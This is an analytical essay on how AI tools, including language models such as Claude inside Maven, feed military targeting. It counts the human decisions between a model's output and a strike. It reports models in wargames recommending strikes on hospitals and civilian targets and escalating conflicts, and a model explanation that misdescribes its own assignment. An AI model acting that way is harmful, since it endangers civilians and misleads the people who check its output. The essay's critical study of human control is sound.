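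The two totals match because both routes end with the same five approvals, but the approvals offer different protection on each route. Anyone giving an approval could discover that the warehouse holds pipe if they had the right information, but they couldn't restore an option that the commander never saw. For example, a pilot can refuse to bomb the bridge but can't decide to jam the brigade's radios instead.

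### The Air Force's experiments

The shortest path for a plan has an H of three because a "course of action" can be much smaller than a campaign. In the Air Force's experiments, it can be one aircraft and one weapon assigned to one target.

The Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) are experiments that began in Las Vegas in April 2025. For the second sprint, that summer, six company teams and one Air Force team watched crews match aircraft and weapons to targets, then wrote software to help them. Crews with the software competed against crews without it. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said the software produced ten options in roughly eight seconds, while the human crew produced three in 16 minutes.

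Not all ten were usable. In Claude's example, the software might recommend a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud cover. The official account, Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*, was more positive. It reported that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

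In the third sprint, held in September 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as planning an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met the same standard.

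That compares the best machine with people in general. Henley does not give scores for the other tools, or the number of plans behind the percentages. Ohlund, who led the project, listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. One operator was a junior airman with no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background documents, and the operators forgot parts under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all that material in advance so its software could use it.

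The simulation also did not fully include weather, so organizers had to announce effects such as closed airfields manually. The third sprint is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described after the second sprint.

It isn't clear that language models produced any of these scores. Henley quotes Ohlund on the risk of invented output "particularly when utilizing LLMs", though Ohlund said his team saw none in the third sprint. His warning suggests that some of the tools included LLMs, but neither article identifies the technology behind the 97%, and a tool that produces 300 weapon pairings per problem may well be a conventional search program. The results show only what some planning software can do with well-prepared data.

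The speeds also don't shorten T, which starts when the output appears. A crew with an hour to solve a problem has 59 minutes to review options if software drafts them in one minute, and 41 if people draft them in 19. The extra 18 minutes are a gain for human control, provided that nobody shortens the hour. But more options take longer to check. At two minutes each, ten options need 20 minutes, more than the human crew in the second sprint spent writing its three.

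Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in his team's model for producing an executable plan. In the latest sprint, which Henley (2026) described in September, a crew under a Space Force leader worked alongside Air Force battle managers and software developers. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports that the sprint also tested a government-owned approach to acquiring command software.

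### Language models in the commander's chair

Other researchers have tested named language models, but they usually had the model make the decision instead of advising a person. In Li and colleagues' scenarios, the model acted as a tactical commander and had to write its own course of action. The legal score is the share of cases in which a legal limit applied and the model's recommendation respected it.

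| Model | Legally compliant | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The last three are small models that can run on a laptop, and they sometimes recommended strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. The large commercial models made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when a plan had several aims. Models that gave non-compliant answers had usually failed to identify that a legal limit applied. Five of the nine models could reason at length before answering, and doing so raised their compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

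Refusals were a poor sign of legal judgment. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude but complied with the law less often when it answered. The commercial models refused every scenario drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union.

The paper gives January and February 2026 as the test dates, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5.4 until March, so at least one detail is wrong. The wide gap between large and small models is more credible than the ranking of the top three.

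Drinkall tested older models in a simulated air war between six invented countries. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. The list included strikes on civilian targets, such as a refugee camp. Llama 3.1 chose at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its 30 simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in about a sixth. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90, though only the gap between Llama and Gemini was statistically clear. Expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

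These rates show that models given identical instructions can differ in how much harm they accept, and Drinkall concludes that choosing a model is partly a choice about legal and moral risk. The rates don't predict what a headquarters would do, because a real staff should never offer a commander the option to bomb a refugee camp.

Escalation, the tendency to make a conflict more violent, has been studied for longer. Elbaum and Panter built on a wargame by Rivera and colleagues in which five models each ran eight countries. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly. Elbaum and Panter also describe a study by Jensen and colleagues, who gave seven models 400 geopolitical scenarios and found that Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

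Elbaum and Panter tested whether an ordinary user could reduce escalation. They ran a simplified version of the wargame with a small model, Mistral-7B, ten times for each setting. They first lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, from 1 to almost 0. The average escalation score fell by 48%. Then they restored the temperature and added fewer than 50 words to the prompt, telling the model to consider ways to de-escalate. The score fell by 57%, and nuclear attacks, which had been rare, disappeared.

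They argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are therefore premature. Ten runs of one small model can't support such a broad conclusion, which they partly acknowledge by asking others to repeat the test on more models. The result is also an argument for restrictions, because if 50 words can make a model this much more peaceful, different words could presumably make it more aggressive.

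### Who writes the menu

A commander who can reject every option still depends on someone or something else to supply the options. Suppose the model lists five ways to cut off the rocket brigade, and all five are bombing plans, against depots, bridges, trucks, fuel and a headquarters. The list omits jamming the brigade's radios and waiting for the convoy to leave town. The commander studies all five plans carefully and approves the least destructive. That approval is effective by any reasonable test, but the model's list had already limited the choice to bombing.

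A list of options can also steer a choice in less obvious ways. The first option gets more attention. Ten drafts may be ten versions of one idea, which makes a narrow choice look like a wide one. When software generates 300 solutions to a problem, as in the second DASH sprint, nobody will read them all. Another program has to rank them, and whoever wrote the ranking rule has decided which few the commander sees.

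H excludes people who act before the output exists. An engineer who adds 50 words to a prompt may change every plan the model drafts for a year, and so may the official who chooses the model. Their decisions belong on the list of earlier permissions, with the exact prompt and settings if anyone can obtain them.

Military staffs would reply that they have always filtered the options a commander sees. Planners could always place their favorite between two weak alternatives. In the second DASH sprint, the human crew offered three options and the software offered ten. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third sprint, told Henley that some of the software's drafts were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. A model might give a commander more options, and the commander can ask it for five more ideas without making staff work through the night.

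This reply is right about filtering in general, but a commander can find out more about a的 human planner's filtering than about a model's. A commander who has worked with a chief planner for a year knows that planner's habits, and can ask what the planner threw out and why. If planners begin with a model's draft, there may be nobody to ask, because no person may ever have considered the missing option. This is less likely if planners still write some options of their own before they look at the model's, but Nguyen's phrase "starting point" suggests that at least some would not.

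The existing experiments can't show how much this matters. The DASH results cover the speed and quality of options, and the tests of language models show what the models choose when no human intervenes. A direct test would give similar groups of commanders the same problem, with options from a staff, a model or both, and compare their choices. If the choices were much the same, the staffs' reply would hold. If commanders with the model's options chose bombing far more often, their full authority would matter less than it appears to. Headquarters could also keep every discarded draft and check how often the final order began as the model's first suggestion.

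## Target nomination

Suppose the analyst gives the model the same 200 reports but asks which of the rocket brigade's sites to attack. The output might be a row in a table: "riverside warehouse", a pair of coordinates and a priority of 4 out of 60. The row keeps even less of the informant's story than the summary did, and targeting software can use it directly. The model has proposed a specific target, and someone has to decide whether to put it into the approval process.

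### Three clicks on a map

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, publicly showed how a target enters that process when he demonstrated Maven at AIPCon 9, a Palantir event. The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, which draws on Reuters, describes what appears to be the same talk, in March 2026, as a demonstration of weapons targeting in the Middle East. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* provides a machine-made transcript of Stanley's words, which may contain small errors.

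Project Maven had built good computer vision models and tried them in Scarlet Dragon, an exercise with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The operations center still ran on whiteboards and PowerPoint slides, so the detections sped up one person's work but were then held up by everyone else's. Stanley concluded from this failure that the workflow was the real problem. He now works through nine questions when he tries to improve a decision. The first is what the decision is, and another is how far the change will reduce human input.

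In the demonstration, a user sees a detection worth pursuing on a map that combines several data feeds. The user moves it into the targeting workflow with what Stanley described as "left click, right click, left click". The detection then moves across a board on which every column "produces a different type of decision-making process". The software then suggests the best asset to attack the target, someone selects an option, and the staff can act on it from the same system. Stanley said people used to do this by moving detections by hand through "about eight or nine systems", which took hours.

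The number of systems is approximate. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Stanley was saying Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, which covers the same remarks, describes them as separate systems that personnel used to analyze data. Nobody has published a list of them or shown which ones passed data to which, so the figure can't be turned into a value for S.

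H is at least two in the demonstration, because someone chooses the detection and someone selects the asset. The columns may add more decisions, but a target could move between them either because a commander approved the strike or because a clerk dragged it across. T is blank because Stanley said only that the time had fallen "significantly". Flecto's summary of the talk names the columns and gives a time in minutes, but Stanley says neither in the transcript, so the count excludes both.

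The detections Stanley described come from computer vision, and he did not mention a language model. A language model's proposal could presumably enter the board in the same way.

### What the click decides

The analyst's click puts the warehouse on the board as a candidate target. Under the 2018 doctrine, the warehouse still needs a complete target folder, validation, nomination by one of the force's components and the joint force commander's approval. The analyst has no power to grant the last three. By clicking, the analyst decides only that colleagues should spend time on the warehouse, which can be the right decision even if the crates turn out to hold irrigation pipe.

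The word "nominate" is easy to misread because sources use it for different steps. In the doctrine, a component "nominates" a target for a particular period after the target has passed validation. Flecto's summary uses the word for the clicks at the very start, although Stanley doesn't. A report that software "nominated" 500 targets could therefore mean that 500 rows appeared on a board, or that commanders wanted to strike 500 validated targets tomorrow.

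The click still counts toward H because the analyst can decline to make it. It is also the only check on omitted targets. If the analyst skips a fuel depot that the model ranked tenth, no board will discuss the depot.

When an analyst had to write up each candidate by hand, the effort discouraged weak ones. Now an analyst can click to nominate a weak candidate in seconds, and the validation board may need several minutes to review it. If the board's working day stays the same length, every extra candidate leaves less time for the others. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* quotes Peter Asaro of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, who asks to what degree people actually review the targets on such lists before they authorize attacks, but no public record shows how much review takes place.

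The closest thing to a figure comes from Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports him saying that 50 people once needed two weeks to plan 1,000 strikes for a single day, and that one person can now do it in four hours. If the 50 worked ten eight-hour days, they spent four hours on each strike, while the one person spends about 14 seconds. This is a vendor's claim about planning, so it gets a D. Other people would presumably have prepared the target folders in both cases, but a planner with 14 seconds per target could not check the reports behind any of them, so that planner's decision would be nominal.

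Every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, has been able to get Maven accounts since 1 October 2026, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). An account might not include permission to put a target on the board, and the Marine Corps has not said publicly who has that permission.

### Counting a planned strike

In deliberate targeting, the model's row about the warehouse passes through the steps below. "Doctrine" means the 2018 joint publication.

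| Step | Who can stop the strike | Adds to H | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry on the board | Analyst who accepts the model's proposal | 1 | Inferred from Stanley's demonstration |
| Validation | Head of the validation board | 1 | Doctrine |
| Nomination for a period | Component commander | 1 | Doctrine |
| Collateral damage estimate | Secretary of Defense or President, if the estimate exceeds the regional limit | 0 or 1 | Doctrine |
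| Legal review | Nobody, because the lawyer advises | 0 | Doctrine |
| Coordination board and approval of the target list | Joint force commander or a delegate | 1, in a batch | Doctrine for the approval, inferred for the board |
| Air plan | Air component commander | 1, in a batch | Doctrine |
| Check on the day | Operations center's duty chief | 1 | Doctrine for the check, inferred for the person |
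| Attack | Crew | 1 | Doctrine for the mission, inferred for the power to refuse |

H is therefore at least seven, or eight if the case goes to Washington because of the expected harm to civilians. The coordination board is a meeting where staff from across the force review the merged list. If the board only advises the joint force commander, it adds nothing to H. If the commander has delegated the approval to the head of the board, the head replaces the commander in the count. Engagement authority has no separate row because the commander who approves the list normally holds it or has delegated it. That is also an inference, and H would be higher in a headquarters that required a separate order to attack.

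The lawyer's row may be changing without affecting H. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* reports, citing the *Guardian*, that Maven uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike, but does not indicate whether a lawyer checks the result. H would be seven either way, but a commander who receives a program's assessment instead of a lawyer's has lost an adviser who could argue back. The note on legal advice beside the commander's decision should therefore record who or what wrote the advice.

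The count is also seven for a summary that feeds a target folder, because the same analyst reads the output first and the same six people follow. But the analyst does less when the model proposes a target. To pass on the summary, the analyst had to open a folder and write a description of the warehouse, and might have hesitated over the word "storage", whereas a proposed target only requires the analyst's agreement. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the *Washington Post* that AI lets the military develop "targeting packages" at machine speed. If a model also fills in the folder, the validation board may be reading a case that no person wrote.

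Defense One describes how Maven cross-references military databases with open sources, such as social media posts, to find potential targets. Many buildings in those databases may have passed validation long before the model produced any output. If so, that validation belongs on the list of earlier permissions, H falls to six, and the model has contributed only a ranking.

A ranking can still determine whether a strike happens. If the model moves the warehouse from 90th place to fourth, that may put it above the cutoff set by the available aircraft and weapons. The commander can move it back, but would need a reason to look at that entry among hundreds. The validation may also be years out of date.

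### Counting an urgent strike

Now suppose that a model reads an intercepted message alongside a list of vehicle detections, and proposes that a long truck under a highway bridge is a missile launcher. It could drive away at any moment, so the staff use dynamic targeting:

1. An analyst accepts the proposal and puts it on the board (inferred from Stanley's demonstration).
2. An operations officer validates the target and checks for restrictions and friendly forces (doctrine for the checks, inferred for the single officer).
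3. A commander with engagement authority approves the attack (doctrine).
4. The crew confirms that the truck is the right one and attacks (doctrine for the check, inferred for the power to refuse).

H is four, or three if the commander has delegated engagement authority to the operations officer. A lawyer and a collateral damage specialist may contribute during the second step, but they don't add to H because they are advisers. No public source gives T for a strike that began with a language model's proposal, or the time anyone had to review such a proposal.

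In principle, the software could put the model's proposals on the board without anyone clicking. That would leave only two human decisions, the officer's and the crew's, between the model's output and the explosion. A headquarters might argue that this satisfies the Pentagon policy that humans select all targets, because the officer's approval is the selection. But no public source describes such a route or an order permitting it, so the route appears in a note beside the count, and the shortest path remains three human decisions.

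The analyst's click is no more an order to attack here than it is in the planned strike. But on the planned path six more people can stop the strike, usually over several days, while on the shortest path only two can, and they must decide before the launcher moves again. The analyst may be the only one of the three who has read the intercepted message, so the decision to consider the target may also be the last decision anyone makes about the evidence.

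### What Claude did in Iran

Whether any of this applies to Claude is disputed. The *Washington Post*'s sources described a system that suggested hundreds of Iranian targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. In relaying this report, The Decoder attributes the work to "the system", meaning Maven with Claude embedded in it, while Responsible Statecraft attributes it to "Maven, powered by Claude". Neither version establishes that Claude produced any of the coordinates. Maven might have taken them from a database and Claude might have ranked the targets, or Claude might only have turned an analyst's question into a search.

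Defense One relays Shashank Joshi's account, in which Claude has a smaller role as an interface that coordinates Maven's other modules and doesn't recommend targets directly. Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) cites Reuters for an account somewhere between the two, in which Maven identifies targets and uses Claude to analyze the data Maven has gathered.

The most direct evidence came later, in a BBC report of 5 October 2026 reproduced in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. People familiar with the technology told the BBC that satellite imagery and drone footage organized in Maven went into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential military targets. The claim gets a C because these sources are unnamed. "Identifying" could also mean anything from proposing a building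 to describing one that an analyst had already picked. Still, the claim is hard to reconcile with the view that the model only connected other programs.

Palantir maintains that humans select and approve targets, and Sankar said of AI picking targets, "That's not what's happening." Both statements can be true even if the *Post*'s sources are right, because software can suggest hundreds of targets for people to choose from.

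The table gives the values each account would imply if it were correct. Joshi's account has two columns because a model that coordinates other modules could do so at more than one stage.

| | Claude proposes targets | Claude calls a module that searches for targets | Claude calls a module that pairs aircraft with targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, usual path | At least 7 | At least 7 | At least 4 |
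| H, shortest path | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| S, usual path | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 2 |

In the first column, Claude's text passes to Maven, and the approved target list later passes to the systems that command the force. Claude and Maven count as separate products because the department used Anthropic's model mainly through Palantir's platform, according to Mathews (2026).

In the second column, Claude's text goes to a search module, the results go to Maven's screen, and the approved list moves on as before. This adds a handoff without removing any people. A different search would have returned different buildings, so the analyst and everyone later in the chain still see something derived from Claude's output. The extra handoff makes an error harder to trace. If the search leaves out a recent report that the warehouse is empty, the analyst sees an ordinary list of results and may not know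 that Claude wrote the query.

The third column starts later, when Claude calls the pairing module. The joint force commander has already approved the target list by then, so that approval counts as an earlier permission. Only the air planner who reads the result, the air component commander, the duty chief and the crew can still react to what Claude produced. In an urgent strike with delegated authority, only the officer and the crew can. Defense One lists matching munitions with targets among Maven's core functions, but no public source describes Claude making this call, so the column is an inference from Joshi's general description.

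Claude could therefore be closer to the weapon if it coordinates the other modules than if it proposes targets, even though coordinating sounds more reassuring. A model that proposes targets does so before most of the approvals, while one that coordinates the other modules may be active at every stage, including the last ones. The number of human decisions after Claude's output depends on which calls it could make and on whether a person saw each result before the next program used it. Logs of those calls would settle the question, but neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published any.

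The BBC report also cites a source who had watched a Palantir demonstration and said that officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs, which then went up the chain of command. If a component commander and a joint force commander both read the model's page about the warehouse instead of the folder, H is still seven, but two of the seven have seen only what the model included.

The same sources disagree about how much Maven depended on Claude. Defense One called it an add-on, while Bloomberg's sources, whom Responsible Statecraft cites, called it central. The slow removal suggests that Claude was deeply integrated. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a six-month phase-out on 27 February 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Stanley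 said in March that even starting the transition would take more than a month. The BBC's sources said that the department was still using Claude in operations against Iran in the week before the 5 October report, more than a month after the deadline. But Sankar said that the replacement had no operational impact. If so, Claude may have done a central job that its replacement could also do.

On 11 October 2026, Sankar said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude and was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He added that the people who build applications choose their own models, so two headquarters could run the same board with different models. Anyone counting the human decisions at either headquarters should therefore record which model it uses.

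## Asset tasking

Suppose the staff believe the long truck under the highway bridge is a missile launcher and have approved an attack on it. Someone now has to choose what to send. A language model with a list of the available aircraft and munitions could write "attack the vehicle under the bridge with asset 3". If the next program treats that text as an instruction, asset 3 could be on its way before anyone has read it.

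Asset tasking is the role closest to the weapon, because most of the people who could stop the strike have made their decisions before the language model produces its output. Maven already suggests an asset for each target, but there is no public evidence that it uses a language model to do this.

### Two weapons and two targets

Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to practical decisions, have studied this choice since the 1950s as the weapon-target assignment problem. The standard objective is:

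minimize Σⱼ Vⱼ · Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

- i stands for a weapon and j for a target.
- Vⱼ is the value of target j, a number that the staff choose.
- pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon i destroys target j.
- xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon i goes to target j, and 0 if it doesn't. Each weapon goes to exactly one target.
- Πᵢ means "multiply over all the weapons", and Σⱼ means "add up over all the targets".

The term 1 − pᵢⱼ is the chance that the target survives the weapon. The exponent is 1 if the weapon is assigned to the target and 0 otherwise, so unassigned weapons don't change the product. The product is the chance that the target survives every weapon assigned to it, if the weapons succeed or fail independently. Multiplying this chance by the target's value and summing over all targets gives the expected value of the surviving targets. The best assignment minimizes this total.

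Suppose the launcher is parked and worth 10, while an ammunition truck worth 6 is driving away. The staff have a guided missile and a slow drone. The missile has an 80% chance of destroying the launcher and a 70% chance of destroying the truck. The drone has a 60% chance of destroying the launcher but only a 10% chance of destroying the truck, which it is unlikely to catch.

| Missile goes to | Drone goes to | Launcher value left | Truck value left | Total |
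|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | Truck | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 | 7.4 |
| Truck | Launcher | 10 × 0.4 = 4 | 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 | **5.8** |
| Launcher | Launcher | 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 6 | 6.8 |
| Truck | Truck | 10 | 6 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.62 | 11.62 |

The missile should go to the truck and the drone to the launcher. Sending the best weapon to the most valuable target ranks third because it wastes the drone, though many people would try it first.

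The best assignment depends heavily on the values the staff give the targets. If they rate the truck at 4 instead of 6, both weapons should go to the launcher, and the truck's driver gets away. The formula also does not account for harm to civilians unless someone adds a penalty for it or forbids certain weapon-target pairings.

Two weapons can be assigned to two targets in four ways, but ten weapons can be assigned to ten targets in 10 billion ways. No known method solves every large case quickly, so engineers often use a simpler version of the problem. They give each pairing of weapon and target a score, based on measures such as distance and speed, and look for the set of pairings with the lowest total. When each weapon takes a different target, the Hungarian algorithm, published in 1955, finds that set quickly.

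### A language model that directs interceptors

Autenrieb and Ostermann of the German Aerospace Center gave this job to a language model in an air defense simulation, described in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (November 2025). They object that the usual cost formulas require an engineer to decide in advance how much distance, speed and priority matter, and that the settings for one attack may not suit another. They gave the same measurements to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and let it choose.

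Their loop works as follows:

1. The Hungarian algorithm or a random draw makes the first assignment of interceptors to incoming targets.
2. The program collects the distance and closing speed between each interceptor and each target. It also collects each target's threat level and time to impact, and the priority of each defended site.
3. It puts these figures in a prompt, along with the previous assignment. The prompt tells the model to protect high-priority sites, to prefer targets that are close or urgent, and to avoid changes without a clear advantage.
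4. The model returns a row of numbers, one target for each interceptor.
5. The program checks the row and asks again if it is malformed. After repeated errors or timeouts, a conventional algorithm makes the assignment instead.
6. The interceptors steer toward their targets under a standard guidance law until the next update, when the program returns to step 2.

No human approves anything in this loop, so H is zero.

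Autenrieb and Ostermann describe one two-dimensional scenario, in which ten targets flew toward three defended sites and ten interceptors were already in the air. Each query to the model took one to two seconds. The interceptors had hit every target by 290 seconds, before any target reached a protected zone. They report that conventional algorithms performed about as well, but give no figures.

It is hard to tell how much the model contributed. The targets didn't maneuver, so a good first assignment would have stayed good, and a model could have looked consistent by copying the previous row every time. There was also an interceptor for every target, so the model never had to decide which site to leave exposed, when judgment about priorities would matter most.

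In the paper's sample exchange, the model's row is identical to the previous assignment, but the explanation beside it describes new targets for interceptors 4 and 8. Autenrieb and Ostermann label this a "potential" response, so it may be a mock-up. If a real model did the same, a supervisor who read only the explanation would wrongly believe that the targets had changed.

The software checks also have a weakness. The program forces out-of-range numbers back into range, so an instruction to attack a nonexistent target 12 could become an instruction to attack target 10. A later check that every target has an interceptor would catch this error if ten interceptors faced ten missiles, but could miss it if there were spare interceptors. Sending an extra interceptor after the wrong missile may do little harm, but if the targets were buildings, the same error could direct an attack at a school.

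### The same instruction, three recipients

The interceptors in the simulation had no crews, but the same kind of output could go to a pilot. Suppose an operations officer with delegated engagement authority reads "attack the vehicle under the bridge with asset 3" and approves it. The number of people who can still stop the attack depends on what asset 3 is.

When the tasked asset is a crewed aircraft, the crew can look at the bridge through their own sensors and refuse to attack if the "launcher" is a crane, so H is two.

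H is also two if asset 3 is a remotely piloted drone, but the pilot can see only what the camera shows and needs a working radio link. If jamming cuts the link and the drone is programmed to finish the attack anyway, the pilot loses their decision point during the flight.

Asset 3 could also be a munition that searches an area and selects its own target after launch. If the officer launches it from the same screen, H is one. A separate launch crew with the power to refuse would bring H back to two, but the crew would have to decide before the munition had selected a target.

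Suppose the launcher has driven off and the munition hits a crane half a kilometer away. The officer approved an attack on the launcher and had no chance to pick out the crane. Under the rule for batch approvals, that approval counts only as advance permission, so H for the crane is zero.

| Asset 3 | H, usual path for a planned strike | H, shortest path | Who can stop the attack last |
|---|---|---|---|
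| Crewed aircraft | At least 4 | 2 | Crew |
| Remotely piloted drone | At least 4 | 2, or 1 if the link fails and the drone continues | Pilot |
| Munition that selects its own target | At least 3 | 1 for the approved vehicle, 0 for any other | Officer who launches it |

The usual path includes the air planner, the air component commander and the operations center's duty chief, followed by the crew or pilot if there is one. These steps are partly inferred from the 2018 doctrine. The figures for the munition assume that the duty chief or officer launches it and that the Pentagon has permitted its use under Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons.

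The model's text is the same in every row, so a test of the model alone can't show how many people stand between its output and an explosion. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would correct the habit of looking only at the drone, but a single label for the software wouldn't show the difference between the three recipients. Reviewers would need to assess the software together with each weapon it can task, and again when a unit connects a new one.

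### Options within seconds

The nearest official American program is Agent Network, which the Department of War announced on 25 June 2026. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The department named two contractors, Palantir and Lumbra, a newer company that makes software to coordinate agents. It also said that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders would remain in charge of every decision.

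If so, H is at least one. The promise gets an A, but it describes a system that the department had not fully tested yet.

It is unclear whether the agents will task weapons. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses will be military decision-making and "predictive targeting", and that agents will recommend courses of action. The website of the office in charge, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), gives a wider scope, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. "Execution" could mean that an agent sends orders to aircraft, or only that it updates a display for the people who send them. The office has since been renamed the Super Intelligence Office, according to Soldier Systems Daily (2026), so the website's wording may also change.

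"Within seconds" describes how soon the options appear, so it gives no value for T. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, made similar claims to a House subcommittee in May. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) credited Maven and a companion data platform with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also wrote that the time to synchronize targeting at Central Command had fallen "from weeks to hours". The two claims may refer to different tasks, but Stanley did not define when either period starts or ends.

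Agents may also be unable to do this work reliably. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. He argues that a language model can do only a limited amount of calculation for each token, so it will produce false answers when a task requires more than its tokens allow.

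Weapon-target assignment is a good example of such a task because the number of combinations grows so quickly. An agent could pass the problem to a conventional solver instead of doing the arithmetic itself, then explain the result. The staff would then have to check whether the agent had entered the right values and probabilities.

Checking will be harder if there are many agents. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the program told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge. In May, Stanley counted more than 60,000 agents on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. Most of them presumably do office work, but an officer who receives a bad weapon recommendation from a chain of agents would need a log of each agent's output to find the mistake.

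### Orders by voice

The Pentagon is also trying to let one person direct many drones in ordinary language. On 13 January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the office behind the Thunderforge planning project, opened a contest with up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator" that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch commands into instructions for vehicles (DIU, 2026). The contest is a series of increasingly difficult trials, and companies that fail one are eliminated.

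Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* says the contest aims to let any service member command drones in plain English, without a specially trained pilot for each one. Elon Musk's companies entered, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Bloomberg Government's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, although its submission had advanced.

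The Decoder described the contest as lasting six months, but it was still running in November. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced operators' workload. The department will publish the results when the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). One likely user is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Max Strasiser, who spoke for the program in November, is helping to set up. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by October 2027.

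DroneDJ (2026) reports that people familiar with the contest told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate commands, because language models make errors. This would be a sensible limit, but translation can still involve choosing a target. Suppose an operator says "hit the truck under the bridge" and there are two trucks there. The software has to produce one set of coordinates, so unless it asks which truck the operator meant, it chooses the target itself.

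Voice control also complicates the count because the operator speaks before the model produces any output, which makes the spoken order an earlier permission, however specific it is. If the software displays its translation and waits for the operator to confirm it, H is at least one. If it sends the instructions straight to the drones and nobody has time to intervene, then even though a human gave the order, H is zero.

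DIU's announcement does not describe a confirmation step. In it, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the drone warfare group that helped launch the contest, said that the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. The operator also needs a way to stop the system. One operator with twenty drones may have neither the time to check each instruction nor a clear view of what each drone is about to hit.

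### Scout AI's demonstration

Scout AI, a California company, has publicly demonstrated a system of this kind. In a press release of 18 February 2026, the company describes a video in which its Fury software directs one ground vehicle and several drones (Scout AI, 2026). The commander states an objective, and Fury writes a plan and waits for the commander's approval before sending each vehicle instructions in the format its software accepts.

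When one drone spotted the target vehicle, Fury redirected the others and arranged the next steps by itself, with a human operator "in the loop for supervision". The release mentions a damage assessment but no explosives, while New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* reports that the drones destroyed the target.

Fury builds on existing large language models, according to OODA Loop's summary of a TechCrunch visit to Scout AI. The company intends Fury first for logistics and "soon" for autonomous weapons.

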